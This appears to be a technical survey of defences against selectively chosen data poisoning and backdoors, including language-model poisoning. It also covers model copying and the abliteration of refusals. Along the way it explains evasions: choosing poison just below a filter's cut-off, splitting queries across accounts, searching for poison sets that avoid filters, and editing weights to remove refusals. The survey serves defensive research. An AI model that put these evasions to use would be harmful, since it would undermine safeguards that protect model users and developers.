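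A small poisoning budget may still make detection difficult. If 20 poisoned images form a tight group, each has only 19 poisoned neighbours. With k = 10, the distance to the k-th neighbour is tiny, so the group stands out as unusually dense. With k = 50, the k-th neighbour is a clean image outside the group, and the poisoned images may look isolated instead of crowded. The defender therefore has to set k below the number of poisoned images without knowing that number.

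The mathematical argument for why poisoned images cluster is also weak when there are few of them. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the distance between two feature vectors. The part of it that depends on the attack is proportional to

1 − γ²(1 − 1/C),

where γ is the poisoned share of the data and C measures how much more alike the trigger makes the inputs. If 1% of the data is poisoned, this factor falls by at most 0.01%, however strong the attack. The case for DIFT at low budgets therefore rests on experiments.

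Against DIFT, which images the attacker chooses may matter less than how many. DIFT detects what happens to images after the encoder has learned the trigger, and learning the trigger could make the encoder represent them similarly even if they were very different at the start.

### Checking labels with the attacker's encoder

A defender can download the same public encoders as the attacker. The simplest way to use one is to find each training image's nearest neighbours in feature space and flag the image if most of them have a different label.

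This should work particularly well against DFCS and PFS, because the choices that make their relabelled poison effective would also make it easier to detect. DFCS picks images close to the centre of a cluster, so a chosen cat will usually be surrounded by other cats. Once the attacker relabels it "aeroplane", nearly all its neighbours will have a different label. PFS should be even easier to catch, because it picks images whose features barely move when the trigger is added, so they stay among their original neighbours.

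This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than a test. The closest evidence is *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which reports that a neighbour rule caught over 99% of the poison in two attacks on CIFAR-10. Those attacks kept each poisoned image's correct label but altered the image so that its features resembled another class's, which also placed it among neighbours with different labels.

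False alarms would be manageable. Suppose the rule flags all 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and 3% of the clean ones, because of honest mistakes and ambiguous pictures. Only 1.3% of the roughly 1,520 flagged images would be poisoned. The defender couldn't conclude much about any single image, but could delete all the flagged images and lose 3% of the data, or ask people to review them. An attacker who expected the check could choose images near the boundary between two classes, but this would weaken the attack somewhat.

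Correctly labelled poison is much harder to find this way. The defender can compute the same nearest-neighbour score as the supplier and rank every image by how unusual it is. The poison should rank near the top, but so do harmless pictures of rare cases, such as an aeroplane seen from directly below, and the defender can't use the score to separate them from the poison.

Suppose the supplier poisons 250 images and the victim discards the most unusual tenth of every CIFAR-10 class. This could remove all the poison, but 4,750 of the 5,000 discarded images would be clean, and they may be the most useful ones for training the model to recognise rare cases. The supplier could respond by choosing images from just below the cut-off. The filter would still help somewhat, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the attack weakened as the chosen images became easier.

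### Examining the finished model

Some defenders have only the model, not the training data. Nguyen and colleagues tested three defences for this situation against the wave trigger on CIFAR-10.

STRIP checks inputs as they arrive by blending each one with several other images and measuring the entropy of the model's answers. A strong trigger should force the same answer across the blends, giving low entropy, but triggered and clean inputs had similar entropy. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. Throughout the pruning, the attack was more successful with chosen images than with random ones.

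*Neural Cleanse* searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign a given label to any image, and raises an alarm if one label needs an abnormally small patch. It raised no alarm, but it assumes the trigger is a patch, and the wave covers the whole image. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of sample selection.

Yang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse more fairly, using it against their attack with 20 relabelled images and a patch trigger. They also tried Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations among a network's features, and MM-BD, which looks for a class the model can be made to favour by an abnormally wide margin. They report no results for any of the three in the main text of their paper.

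Those results would be valuable because a small poisoning budget shouldn't hide a backdoor from this kind of inspection. Twenty poisoned images are hard to find in a dataset, but a model that responds to the trigger 98% of the time has learned a strong response to it. A defender might therefore do better to examine the model than the data.

### Training that limits isolated samples

A defender who controls training can weaken the poison without deciding which samples are poisoned. *Not All Poisons Are Created Equal* (Yu Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduced EPIC, which groups the samples in each class by the gradient of their loss at regular intervals during training and drops any sample left alone in its group. EPIC was designed for attacks that make a model misclassify one particular image, and the paper argues that the poisoned samples that make these attacks work become isolated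 in gradient space.

DFCS images might be isolated too, at least early on. A sample with a long error vector has a long last-layer gradient. If a model gives a cat relabelled as an aeroplane a 0.1% chance of being an aeroplane and a 98% chance of being a cat, the error vector has a length of about 1.4. For an ordinary aeroplane recognised with 95% confidence, the length is below 0.1. DFCS also takes its images from different clusters, so they probably won't form their own group.

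But EPIC has only a short time to catch the relabelled cat. Once the model has learned the trigger, the image's error falls almost to zero and its gradient looks ordinary. Networks often learn triggers quickly, so EPIC would have to drop these images near the start of training, when many clean images also have large errors. No results are available for EPIC on chosen backdoor samples, so it is unclear whether it could do this.

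A follow-up, *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* by Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, keeps every sample. It adds as much noise to each image as it can without changing the model's output much, along with some random noise. The noise is meant to disrupt small, carefully designed changes to images, so it would probably work less well against a visible patch.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), by Li, Lyu and colleagues in 2021, instead assumes that models learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. It sets aside the samples whose loss falls fastest early in training, then trains the model to unlearn them. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on their clean-label attack. After ABL, the patch trigger worked 17% of the time when the attacker chose images at random and 68% when the attacker used an encoder to choose them. With the blended trigger, the rates were 29% and 35%.

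ABL assumes that loss falls quickly on poisoned images. Selection may defeat it because the encoder picks images that are hard to recognise, and their loss may fall more slowly than that of easier images with the same trigger. ABL also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images to 79–84%, from about 95% normally.

### Adding clean data

A defender can dilute the poison with clean data without knowing anything about the attack. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data in their language-model experiments but kept the poison sets that SAILS, their learned selector, had chosen for the original amount of clean data. The attack success rate fell to 0% when they used all the data in every update. When they trained on the same data in small batches, the success rate reached 71% in one run.

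The difference probably comes from how each method averages the examples. Suppose 4 examples are poisoned and 200 are clean. If every update uses all the data, the poison makes up about 2% of each update, and doubling the clean data cuts this to about 1%. If the batches hold eight examples, a poisoned example makes up an eighth of any batch it appears in, whatever the size of the dataset. Doubling the clean data adds more clean batches between the poisoned ones but leaves the number of poisoned batches per epoch roughly unchanged.

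This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. Developers normally train in small batches, so the 0% result is not very reassuring. Even the small-batch figures may understate the risk, because an attacker who expected the larger dataset could have chosen examples to suit it.

### A guarantee that covers any choice

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, gives a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of changes to the training data. It has three steps:

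1. Assign each training sample to one of k groups, using a fixed rule that considers only the sample itself.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let the models vote on every input.

Adding or removing one sample changes only one group, because the rule ignores all the other samples. It can therefore change at most one vote.

Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that an image shows a cat and not an aeroplane. If nine votes switch sides, the cat still wins by 26 to 24, and if ten switch, the vote is tied. The answer is therefore safe against ten added or removed training samples if ties go to the cat, and against nine otherwise.

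Altering one sample can change two votes. Adding a trigger may cause the rule to put the sample in a different group, so the old group loses the original sample and the new one gains the altered version. The result of 35 to 15 is therefore safe against any five altered samples if ties go to the cat, or any four if they don't.

The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses samples, because it is based only on vote counts and already assumes the worst case, in which every altered sample gains the attacker two votes. It doesn't depend on the trigger either, since a triggered image is just another input for the models to vote on.

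Splitting the training data lowers accuracy, because with 50 groups each CIFAR-10 model trains on only about 1,000 images. Levine and Feizi's ensemble classified about 70% of test images correctly, compared with roughly 95% for an ordinary network trained on all the data. For at least half of the test images, the guarantee covered nine additions or removals. Altering a sample counts as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee covered only four altered samples.

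DFCS alters 20 training samples. Each altered sample can change two votes, so even a unanimous vote of 50 models is safe against at most 25 changed votes, or 12 altered samples. Covering 20 altered samples requires a lead of at least 80 votes, and therefore at least 80 models, each trained on less data than with 50. With 250 groups, the ensemble's accuracy was only about 56%.

DPA may resist more poison in practice than it can guarantee. If 20 poisoned images are assigned at random to 50 groups, they land in about 17 of them, mostly one per group. A model will seldom learn the trigger from one poisoned image among 1,000. An attacker who knew how images are assigned to groups could adjust them so that several landed in the same group, but that would affect only one vote.

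The method suits classifiers better than chatbots. Training 50 language models would be expensive, and it is unclear how to combine their long written answers by vote.

### Copying under a query limit

Model copying leaves the training data untouched, so defences against it control what the service answers and how often. The most obvious defence is to limit the number of queries, but Podhajski and colleagues designed their attack for limited queries, and the advantage of choosing queries grew as the limit fell. A limit low enough to stop the attack would hinder many honest customers, and an attacker with several accounts could get around it.

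The service can also make its answers less useful by adding noise to the features or class probabilities it returns or, if it returns only labels, by sometimes giving a wrong one. Podhajski and colleagues tested a victim that changed its answer 10% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent with 100 chosen queries. The last column is an estimate, calculated from the victim's normal accuracy, of how often honest customers would get a correct answer.

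| Graph | Copy, no defence | Copy, 10% flipped | Victim, no defence | Victim, 10% flipped (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 82.5 | 79.1 | 94.8 | 85 |
| CS | 78.4 | 77.9 | 93.9 | 85 |
| Physics | 91.2 | 90.0 | 96.0 | 86 |
| Photo | 86.8 | 82.5 | 93.0 | 84 |
| WikiCS | 65.5 | 62.7 | 72.5 | 66 |

The defence lowers the copy's accuracy by 0.5 to 4.3 points, but it lowers the accuracy honest customers get by about 7 to 10. On Physics, the copy becomes more accurate than the service it copies. The copier trains on all the answers together, so a few wrong labels partly average out, while a customer who receives a wrong answer is misinformed.

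Flipping has more effect when the copier has very few queries. With ten queries on Pubmed, a graph of medical papers, flipping lowered the copy's accuracy from 67% to 57%. But a limit of ten queries would make most services useless.

A defence based on measuring coverage might work better against this attack. Dubiński and colleagues proposed one in *Bucks for Buckets* (2023) for services that sell an encoder's features. They observed that copiers' queries cover much more of the feature space than an ordinary customer's, so their service adds more noise as a customer's coverage grows. A selector that sends one query per cluster deliberately maximises coverage, which should make it easier to detect. However, the service might not detect a copier who sends only 100 queries in time, and the copier could again divide them among several accounts.

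### Defenders who choose samples

Defenders can use selection too. DataShield removes the fine-tuning examples most likely to weaken a model's refusals, and some pipelines add randomness to their acquisition functions. More generally, defenders can test a defence against chosen samples to find out how badly it can fail. This is worth doing because CLP and ABL both looked much better against random images than against chosen ones.

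Testers should search for the strongest poison set with the defence switched on. Suppose the set that is strongest without a filter succeeds 72% of the time, but only 5% of the time with one. Another set succeeds 60% of the time, and the filter removes none of it. A tester who tries only the first set will report a success rate of 5%, although an attacker who knows about the filter would get at least 60%.

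SAILS could run such a search because it needs only the final result of each training run, regardless of how the defence works. Muhamed and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, penalising sets that trigger a filter so that the search also learns to avoid detection. The search would take a moderate amount of compute for a small model, though a defence that doubled the training time would roughly double that amount.

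Selection can also be part of the defence. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) protects language models against *abliteration*, in which someone with a model's weights edits them to stop it refusing harmful requests. The attacker runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, finds the direction in feature space that separates their averages, and removes that direction from the weights. INSEP trains the model so that the two kinds of prompt overlap along this direction, while other parts of the training preserve the model's refusals and ordinary answers.

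At each training step, INSEP draws a batch of each kind of prompt and selects the ones that are easiest to tell apart. It then trains the model to make those prompts less separable, where separability is

d = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless),

measured along the direction that separates them.

Suppose four harmful prompts have positions 2, 3, 7 and 8 along that direction, and four harmless ones have positions −1, 0, 1 and 2. For all eight prompts, d is about 2.6. If limited to two of each kind, INSEP selects 7 and 8 with −1 and 0, which raises d to 128. Training then concentrates on the prompts where the difference is clearest. INSEP repeats the selection at every step because which prompts are most separable changes as the model is trained.

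Brugere and colleagues found that their exact method, which chooses the most extreme batch possible, was only slightly better than a quicker one that picks harmful prompts greedily and harmless ones at random. They suggest that the random prompts help by adding exploration. Some of the poison selectors also did better when they combined a score with random choice than when they took only the extremes.

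INSEP chooses from prompt collections that the defender picked. Training on the hardest samples would be riskier if outsiders supplied the data, because an attacker could design poisoned samples to be selected.
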